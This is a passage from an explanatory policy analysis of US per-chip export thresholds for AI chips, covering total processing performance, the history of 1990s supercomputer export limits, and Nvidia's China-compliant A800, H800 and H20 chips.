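# Can Limits on Individual Chips Track AI Capability? Per-Chip Export Thresholds and Their Alternatives

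## What a chip threshold measures and what it is meant to limit

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to obtain a government licence before shipping certain processors to certain countries. The United States introduced its current controls in October 2022, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, has changed them several times since but has kept the per-chip threshold. To set one, BIS picks a measurable property of a single chip, chooses a number, and requires a licence for chips that reach it. Even BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule about foreign data centres that rent out computing power, adds to the chip licence requirements rather than replacing them.

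When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rules, it cited the use of advanced AI models in weapons design, military decision-making and cyber attacks. The government therefore wants to limit what AI systems can do, but it measures the speed of individual chips. How well chip speed can stand in for AI capability depends on what the chip is used for.

### Arithmetic, memory and the links between chips

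A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables. To train one, a computer repeatedly feeds text through the tables, compares the output with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly. During inference, which means running the finished model, the computer takes a user's prompt and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all the computation in both cases is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to running totals. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, does many thousands of these operations in parallel.

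To do arithmetic, the chip must also fetch numbers from its memory. Its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move to and from that memory each second. Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits the chip depends on how many operations the work requires for each byte moved. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the count for one layer of a model. A batch of M tokens passing through a table of N × K weights takes 2MNK operations. If each weight occupies two bytes, the chip reads 2NK bytes of weights, so the layer needs M operations per byte.

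The chip has its own ratio, which is peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. For the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 990 trillion 16-bit operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. The arithmetic units have to wait for data when the batch has fewer than about 295 tokens, and above that number arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) does the same calculation for the H100 NVL, a variant with faster memory and slower arithmetic, and gets 214 operations per byte.

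Training and processing a long prompt both push thousands of tokens through each layer together. When the chip generates a reply, each new token depends on the one before it, so M is roughly the number of users whose replies the chip is generating at that moment, and the chip has to reread the weights at every step. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction, with arithmetic usually limiting prompt processing and memory bandwidth usually limiting reply generation.

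Real workloads can fall well short of both these ceilings. In the *Nondeterminism* tests, which used small batches and 32-bit arithmetic, an Nvidia L40S matched or beat an H100 on four of five layers, despite having less than half the memory bandwidth. The small batches did not contain enough parallel work to use the larger H100 fully.

The remaining speed is interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. No single chip can train a leading model in a useful time, so companies spread the job over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their corrections to the model's weights. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that when this bandwidth is low, chips spend their time waiting for data during training. Nvidia's H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second over the company's own NVLink connection, compared with 128 over the standard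 PCIe slot.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The main US measure covers arithmetic alone. The legal definition of total processing performance (TPP), in the control-list entry for AI chips, 3A090, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the maker's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, typically about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and multiplying by bit length cancels this out. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8. Both come to a TPP of 4,800, which is also the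 threshold the Bureau set in 2022.

If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. The calculation uses the chip's speed on dense matrices, without the gain from skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes skipping zeros, which doubles the stated speed. The dense speed is about 989 trillion, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that uses the H100 as its unit of computing power, has the same number.

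The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, does 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 2022 threshold. The H20 is a cut-down H100 that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the 2023 limits.

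Performance density is the companion measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon itself, and the applicable area counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that modern factories make. BIS added the density measure in 2023 to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together equal a restricted one. If a powerful chip is cut into four equal parts, each has a quarter of the TPP but the same density. Density falls only if the maker leaves silicon idle or uses an older process, and both cost money. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives a density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100, which matches each chip's TPP divided by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres.

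| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

By TPP, about 6.7 H20s equal one H100. That is a fair first estimate for training but badly wrong for writing replies. When memory is the bottleneck, speed follows memory bandwidth (the last column of the table), and the H20 has 4.0 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35, or 19% more. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, and has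 25% less delay between tokens when serving few users at once.

Liu's worked example shows that such work can use very little of the H100's TPP, the number that the export rule controls. A large DeepSeek-type model writing 64 replies at a time needs about 11 operations per byte. The H20 can supply 74 per byte at 8 bits, so when its memory runs at 80% of its maximum, its arithmetic units run at 12% of theirs. The H100 can supply about 590 per byte, and the same calculation puts its arithmetic units at 1.5%.

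TPP understates the performance of some chips and overstates that of others. Nvidia lists the H200 with the same arithmetic speeds as the H100, so their TPP is identical, though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and 43% more memory bandwidth. TPP also has no term for software or interconnect. The H20 keeps the H100's full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, comes close to the H100 on paper, while researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well.

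### From a chip to a capable model

A chip's speed is one term in a product. Liu defines utilisation as the operations that a job needs, divided by the time it takes multiplied by the chip's peak speed. Turn that around, allow for more than one chip, and the result is:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s at an assumed 40% of their peak speed for 90 days. They perform 10,000 × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To match that with H20s, the company would need about 67,000 of them for 90 days, or 10,000 for 600 days. Utilisation may fall in a bigger cluster because there is more traffic between chips. At 30%, the company would need 89,000 H20s to finish in 90 days.

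A per-chip threshold limits the peak speed of each chip. It does not limit the number of chips or the training time, and it affects utilisation only indirectly, by forcing the buyer into larger clusters. The threshold is still a real burden, because the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing. McGuire puts that growth at 4.2 times a year since 2018. A buyer who cannot get faster chips has to keep up mainly by buying more of them, because there is little room to increase training time or utilisation.

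Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because better methods and data get more out of the same number of operations. For this reason *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), whose subtitle refers to the "futility" of hardware-centric controls, urges Washington to track how efficiently Chinese laboratories use their hardware as well as how good their models are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues, however, that the same advances typically help those who train larger models too. If both sides gain in proportion, the side with more computing power stays ahead, but the other side still reaches any given level of capability sooner than its chips alone would suggest.

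Capability also depends on computing power at the time of use. More computing lets a model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or run more copies of itself. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that inference has become central to training and fine-tuning models and to raising their capabilities once they are in service. TPP suits training, so it was easier to defend when most capability came from training. The H20 is good at inference, which has grown in importance.

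### Three things "track" can mean

People who ask whether chip limits can track AI capability often mean different things. They may be asking about ranking (whether a chip that scores higher on the threshold's metric does more for AI), bounding (whether the threshold limits what a buyer can build), or durability (whether a threshold that made sense one year still makes sense a few years later).

TPP ranks chips tolerably well for training but poorly for token generation. The rule that a chip's highest TPP counts, whatever the bit length, adds another distortion. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025, calculates three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the B300's TPP is 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8. Yet at the end of 2025 IFP knew of no leading company that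 used this extra speed to train large models. For a company that trained in 8 bits, TPP overstated the B300's performance relative to older chips by 50%.

Limiting total training compute is the hardest test for a per-chip threshold, because training compute depends on how many chips are used and the threshold doesn't count them. No TPP limit caps the compute that a buyer with enough money, electricity and chips can assemble. At most, a threshold raises the number of chips needed for a given result, and therefore the cost.

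A fixed limit falls further behind the best chips as hardware improves. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a limit set at the level of today's best chip will equal about a seventh of the best chip in four years. The limit will still work if Washington wants to hold China below a fixed level of hardware, but Washington will have to raise it regularly if it wants to keep China a fixed distance behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under the limits in force in 2025, the best American chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export, and that the December 2025 decision to permit H200 sales cut this ratio to 3.54.

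A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary products over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected this in 2023 and exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. A given rise in TPP also corresponds to a smaller gain on memory-bound work than it used to, because memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years and each generation of chips can do more arithmetic for every byte it can fetch.

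### The case against chip limits, and the basic reply

Critics make three complaints, each matching one of the weak points above. The first problem to arise is redesign. Once a limit is published, a chip maker knows exactly what to build and can cut whatever the rule measures while keeping or improving the rest. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both TPP and density with its new chips for China, which were ready as samples within weeks of the 2023 rule.

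The aggregation objection to per-chip thresholds is that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, even if inefficiently. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists this among the oversights of the 2022 rule. IFP goes further and says that where chips can be networked in similar ways, per-chip figures have "limited strategic relevance" and performance per dollar matters instead. IFP wants tighter controls, and it uses the argument as a reason to keep the H200 from China, since Chinese companies could simply buy more of them. Aggregation is therefore not an objection to export controls as such.

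Critics complain that chip thresholds need repeated revision, both because hardware improves and because chipmakers redesign products to fall below the limits. As Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to fall below a threshold but still make AI possible, she would control that chip the very next day. The threat has some force, but it implies that the rule will always be one product behind.

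Defenders answer that a threshold can be an imperfect measure as long as it raises the cost of computing power for the buyer and an exporter can apply it at the point of sale. TPP is easy to apply, since an exporter can classify a chip from its data sheet without knowing what the customer plans to do with it. Companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed several ways of calculating speed, and the 2023 definition resolved this by using the maker's own published figures.

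*International Security Applications* calls technical thresholds "always imperfect, but still feasible". It cites the 2023 revision, saying that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention afterwards. People do not smuggle what they can buy legally, so the revised definition must have covered chips that buyers wanted. But "replaced" is too strong, because the H20 was on legal sale after that revision. The smuggling also shows that a check at the point of sale does not control where chips go afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what the controls assume but do not themselves provide: ways to verify the end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent buyers from renting equivalent power or combining weaker chips.

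The claim about cost holds up better. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar spent on the B300 bought 5.16 times as much TPP as one spent on the H20, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on the H200. IFP puts the cost penalty for training on H200s at only about 50%, and much of the gap between the two estimates comes from counting the B300's 4-bit speed. The H20's fivefold price for arithmetic is a serious handicap in training, but IFP thinks the Chinese government would at least partly subsidise a 50% premium.

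McGuire adds that large numbers of chips are harder to obtain than critics suppose. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, their total computing power would still be less than half that of Nvidia's output. This is a strong argument about chips that China has to make itself. It is much weaker for Nvidia's compliant chips, which are made in the same well-supplied factories as the restricted ones and which a per-chip threshold lets customers buy in any number.

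## Export limits on computers before 2022

The United States limited computer exports by speed long before it applied the idea to AI chips. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a US government-commissioned Stanford study, traces the policy back to the 1940s. Through the mid-1980s, exporters needed government approval to send nearly any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made that rule unenforceable because factories around the world were making millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped restricting machines such as the IBM PC-XT, and it then needed a way to distinguish the computers it would still restrict from those it wouldn't.

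Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which were listed by name. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

### How the government counted operations

The formula behind that number was composite theoretical performance (CTP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first works out the rate R, in millions of operations per second, for each computing element (typically an arithmetic unit). The second step adjusts R for word length WL, the number of bits in each number:

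TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The last step adds the elements together, counting the fastest in full and discounting the others:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is 0.75 for processors that share a memory. The word-length factor is 1 at 64 bits, so a processor that performs 1,000 million 64-bit operations per second scores 1,000 MTOPS. A computer with sixteen of these processors sharing one memory scores 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250 MTOPS. CTP therefore covered a whole computer, whereas today's TPP covers one chip.

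The word-length adjustment gave too much weight to operations on short numbers, a flaw TPP avoids by multiplying by the full bit length. At 32 bits the factor is two-thirds, so if the same processor can do 2,000 million 32-bit operations per second, it scores 1,333 at that length. The formula uses the processor's highest score across word lengths. Cheap processors later gained multimedia instructions that work on short numbers, and the Bureau found that counting these instructions overstated the processors' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two.

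### A limit that followed the market

The table gives the limits for sales to countries such as China and Russia. The first two figures, from Goodman and colleagues, are the speeds at which a machine counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards. The rest are the speeds above which a civilian buyer needed a licence. Those up to August 2000 come from *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The 2001 limit comes from the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, and the 2002 limit comes from GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

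| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| In force before August 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose 27-fold from 1996 to 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Military buyers in these countries at first faced a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, but the government abolished this separate limit in August 2000. For a less sensitive group of countries, the limit rose from 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 45,000 in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), and the government removed it in January 2001. Only the limit for countries such as Iran and North Korea stayed the same, at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor.

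Officials set the limits according to what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit at 28,000. Such forecasts could also overestimate the market. The Bush administration justified its increase partly by the expected spread of 32-processor machines. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, GAO later found that these had not become widely available, and that Hewlett-Packard, the main backer of the chip in question, had yet to sell a server with more than 16 processors.

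A limit set this way follows commercial supply and need not reflect military danger. The law required the President to report on every military use that a higher limit would allow. GAO found that an earlier study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and that the President's August 2000 report covered 22. The Defense Department later replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too quickly to list in full. That may well be true, but without such a list the government cannot say what a given threshold protects.

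### Was there anything left to control?

Goodman and colleagues tried to find a sounder basis for choosing the threshold. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are capable of working on those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them.

They turned these conditions into a test with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machine that a hostile country can get anyway, either because it makes the machine itself or because Western sellers cannot keep track of the ones they sell. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military application that requires a faster machine. A threshold between the two bounds can work, unless the uncontrollable machines are already fast enough for every application that matters,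 in which case there is no gap to place it in.

Deciding whether a machine is uncontrollable takes some judgement. The study considered six properties: physical size, age, ease of upgrading, the number of units sold, the use of dealers and the price of the cheapest version. Manufacturers' estimates of how many installations they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrades were a particular worry because a customer could buy a small machine and add processor boards later without the manufacturer knowing. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of one machine for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. Compliant chips later raised a similar problem, except that the manufacturer, rather than the buyer, changed the hardware.

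In mid-1995 the test gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. At least 250 computers installed worldwide were faster than that. There was a gap between the lower bound and the first cluster of military applications, which began at around 7,000 MTOPS. *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced that October, and 7,000 MTOPS became the new civilian limit.

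The gap was real, but it was narrow and moving. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They also found that many weapons-development applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and that the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was already impossible to control. The computing needed for a given problem tends to fall as algorithms improve, while freely available machines get faster, so these machines eventually become capable of solving it. New applications that need more computing can justify keeping export controls, but the controls no longer restrict the older applications.

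Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker, and that it had become hard to find an extremely important application that a hostile country would pursue effectively and that computer controls would seriously hinder.

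### Clusters

The 1995 study excluded clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network, from its lower bound. Nobody could control clusters, because every part was on open sale and the software was free. There was also no approved way to calculate their CTP. But their networks were ten to a hundred times worse than the internal connections of a purpose-built parallel computer, in both capacity and delay. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results. Goodman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to treat a cluster as equal to an integrated machine with the same nominal speed.

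By May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee had reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set for single machines the following year. GAO concluded in 2000 that the control system was "ineffective" because it could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled computers. Knowledge of how to build clusters was also widespread. GAO printed a photograph of one at a research centre in India, which export rules placed in the same group as China and Russia.

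GAO's evidence against the controls is slightly weaker than its conclusion implies. Its review cites an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but running the clusters took a lot of skilled labour, and some problems could not be split up at all. Controls on single machines therefore still limited what buyers could do, though far less than a limit of 28,000 MTOPS suggested.

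GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the limits but endorsed none. They included counting processors, tying the limit to a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, fitting exported machines with monitoring devices, and rating a computer by the maximum number of processors it could hold. Most did not address clusters. Controlling network equipment would have addressed them, but officials and manufacturers told GAO that factories all over the world already made it. They said such a control could work only if the technology came solely from the United States or from countries bound to enforce the same rules.

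People drew opposite conclusions from this. In June 2001 a 28-member CSIS commission from industry, government and universities published *Computer Exports and National Security in a Global Era*. The commission argued that powerful computers are not essential to building weapons and called for revising controls left over from the Cold War, according to Washington Technology's *Study: Discard Export Controls On Computer Hardware*. Senators Fred Thompson and John Warner opposed lifting the hardware controls. Warner, who had asked GAO for its review, saw the failure of the controls as a reason to look for better ones, and GAO likewise recommended a panel of experts to find some.

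The article also quotes a proposal to control specialised military software, on the grounds that nobody can develop a next-generation fighter with commercial code. Most of the officials and manufacturers GAO had interviewed saw little benefit in software controls, because secrecy rules already covered the software that governments could control and the rest was too easy to copy.

### Adjusted peak performance

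In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which it measures in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, and APP counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter multiplies the peak speed of each processor in a computer by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 WT.

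Take a computer with 200 ordinary processors, each running at 2.5 billion cycles per second and completing four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor does 10 billion operations per second, so together they do 2 trillion:

APP = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 WT

A non-vector computer with a peak speed of 2 trillion operations per second scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 WT, which is under the limit, so the exporter needs no licence. A vector computer with half that peak speed scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 WT and does need one. The weights roughly adjust for how much of its peak speed a computer reaches in practice. Vector machines tended to reach more of theirs on the scientific problems that worried the government, and the Bureau called 0.3 a "rough approximation". The Bureau also considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but rejected them because they were hard to define or needed more confidential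 data from manufacturers.

The Bureau responded to clusters mostly by relaxing its limits. It explained that the 0.75 WT limit recognised what Chinese clusters of ordinary machines could already do, while keeping controls on specialised computers that clusters could not easily replace. This was sensible by Goodman's test, but the change of units made it hard to see how large the relaxation was. GAO found that 28 of the 29 computers for which Commerce had issued licences since the 2002 increase would no longer need one, and that officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. A later rule, whose summary is reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, raised the limit again after a 2009 international agreement.

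APP would be a poor measure of AI chips because a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at 8 or 16 bits. BIS also explained in its 2023 rule that it kept APP separate from the 3A090 measure because APP describes the aggregate performance of many chips, while 3A090 applies to a single chip. Experience in the 1990s suggests that going back to a measure of whole computers would not answer the objection that per-chip limits ignore aggregation. CTP combined the performance of all the processors in a machine, but it still did not capture clusters, because customers joined the machines together after delivery.

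### How far the precedent applies to AI chips

On most of Goodman's six properties, AI chips look more like the workstations that the government gave up controlling than the supercomputers it could track. They are small, Nvidia sells them by the million, and many reach customers through server makers and resellers. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, well below the half-million at which the 1995 study assumed university departments and company divisions start buying for themselves. Customers can expand a system by adding more chips. The study also assumed that a machine became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once a second-hand market had formed, and the smuggling of AI chips since 2023 fits that reasoning.

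The case for controls on AI chips rests on their limited supply. In the 1990s, a country that could not buy a supercomputer could build one from parts sold on the open market. India imported a Cray in 1986 under conditions that kept most of its scientists from using it. By 1992, Indian engineers had built the Param 8600 out of 64 nodes using ordinary commercial processors, although India had no advanced chip industry. A Chinese company that wants to do the same with AI chips has fewer suppliers. A handful of companies design the leading chips, and they depend on very few factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan. By McGuire's estimates, China's own output is small by comparison. This concentration of supply is the biggest difference from the MTOPS years, and it means that the lower bound of controllability need not rise as fast as the best Western chip improves. But the argument does not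 apply to compliant chips, which Chinese companies can buy on the open market, as India could buy the Param's processors.

The need for fast links also helps export controls more than it did in 2000. Training a large model is closer to weather prediction than to image analysis in how much it depends on those links. The fastest ones, such as NVLink, come from the chip's own maker and work with its chips, so they come much closer to meeting the condition that GAO's interviewees set for controlling network equipment. This helps only if US rules restrict the links. The H20 kept the H100's full interconnect speed, so its buyers did not face the slow networks that held back the clusters of the 1990s.

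Falling computing requirements are a harder problem to solve. As training methods improve, a given level of AI capability takes less computing, just as a given weapons calculation did, so a threshold can only delay the point at which permitted hardware is enough. But the largest AI training runs keep growing quickly, so there are always new systems that need hardware above the threshold. The value of the delay depends on how much a lead of a year or two matters. The MTOPS record cannot settle that, because the government never worked out how much its thresholds hindered the countries they targeted.

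## The October 2022 threshold and the A800 and H800

The first American rule on AI chips set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed them in entry 3A090, which required a licence for sales to China:

- Processing: the chip's TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS refined this measure and gave it that name a year later.
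- Interconnect: the chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, adding together both directions and all inputs and outputs.

The rule did not count traffic between a chip and its working memory, so it left memory bandwidth unlimited. A chip met the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second if it could be programmed to reach that rate, so makers could not avoid the rule by putting a removable software lock on a fast chip. The companion entry, 4A090, extended the license requirement to computers containing a controlled chip. Officials would review license applications with a presumption of denial. The chip limits took effect on October 21, 2022.

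Both numbers fit Nvidia's A100 closely. Its TPP was just above the processing limit, and its NVLink connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

### Why BIS combined the two limits

At a public briefing that month, the assistant secretary responsible for the rule said that the limits covered only chips that were both very fast and able to send data to other chips very rapidly (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). The government now wanted as large a lead over China as possible, rather than a set one, but it also wanted to disrupt ordinary trade as little as it could. Requiring a chip to reach both limits kept the list of controlled products short.

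The combination also reflected what CSIS describes as the assumption that AI capability comes from fast chips and the ability to network large numbers of them. A company can divide the training of a large model among chips in several ways. It can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different training text, then combine the groups' corrections to the model after every step. It can give each chip a few of the model's layers and pass the results from chip to chip. Or it can split single matrix multiplications among chips and combine the partial results within each layer, which engineers call tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because the chips exchange results many times for every batch of text.

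If the theory was right, the interconnect limit would have answered the objection that buyers could combine many permitted chips, even though the rule applied only to individual chips. A Chinese company could buy as many permitted chips as it liked, but the links between them would be too slow for them to work as one large computer, much as slow networks had limited the clusters of the 1990s.

The double test also had the advantage of excluding high-end gaming cards, which do a great deal of arithmetic but have little need for fast links to other cards. When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition in 2023, it had to write a separate licence exception for consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

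The drawback was that a chip maker had to get under only one of the limits. A chip that exchanged 599 gigabytes per second needed no licence under 3A090, however high its TPP was.

### What Nvidia changed

Nvidia had advance notice of the October rule, since it and its competitor AMD had announced in late August 2022 that the government had restricted their leading chips. By early November, Chinese computer sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800, as Lee reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (2022). Nvidia confirmed that production had begun in its third quarter, which ended in October, so the compliant chip was in production no later than a few weeks after the rule. One large server maker offered the A800 in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

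According to a Chinese distributor's specifications, the A800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, a third less than the A100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the A100's. Nvidia told Lee that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which addressed the rule's wording on programmable chips. An analyst Lee interviewed called the A800 a repackaged A100 but thought the slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

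The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Nellis and Lee (2023) reported in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Nvidia would not tell the reporters how it differed from the H100, but a source in the Chinese chip industry said the main change was a transfer rate about half as fast. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), engineers at DeepSeek, later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia had cut NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and also reduced the chip's 64-bit speed.

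| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | 9.7 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | 9.7 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 | 34 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 | 0.8 (plug-in card) |

These speeds are for the modules that go into large servers. The exception is the H800's 64-bit speed, which is for a slower plug-in card and comes from a vendor page, AFOX's *TESLA H800*. NVIDIA lists the equivalent H100 card at 26 trillion 64-bit operations per second. CSIS gives the H800's interconnect bandwidth as 300 gigabytes per second, but Zhao and colleagues, who trained a model on the chip, and AFOX both put it at 400. The rule counted every input and output, so the 128 gigabytes per second over the H800's standard PCIe slot brought its total to 528,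 only 12% below the limit.

The H800 had three times the arithmetic speed of the A100, and its TPP was more than three times the processing limit. The rule still allowed it because its links were a third slower than the A100's. In 2023, Nvidia could therefore sell China a better chip than the A100, which the rule had banned in 2022.

Neither of the 3A090 limits covers 64-bit speed. The most likely reason for cutting it is another part of the same rule, which restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within a certain physical volume. An H100 card reaches 51 trillion 64-bit operations per second using its matrix units, so a supercomputer would need about 2,000 H100s to reach 100 petaflops, compared with 125,000 H800s. Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic to simulate physical systems, including nuclear explosions and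 hypersonic flight, and BIS had named both kinds of weapon among its reasons for the rule. The H800 was therefore nearly useless for these weapons simulations but kept all of the H100's speed at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI companies use.

For AI training, the H800's weakness was that its communication was slow relative to its arithmetic. An A100 performs 520 16-bit operations in the time it takes to exchange one byte over NVLink. The H100 performs about 1,100, and the H800 nearly 2,500. To keep an H800 busy, engineers had to train with far less communication per operation.

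### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the theory

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained a language model on 2,048 H800s. NVLink connected the eight chips within each server, and InfiniBand, a slower network, connected the servers. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model beat other openly available models and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of 2024.

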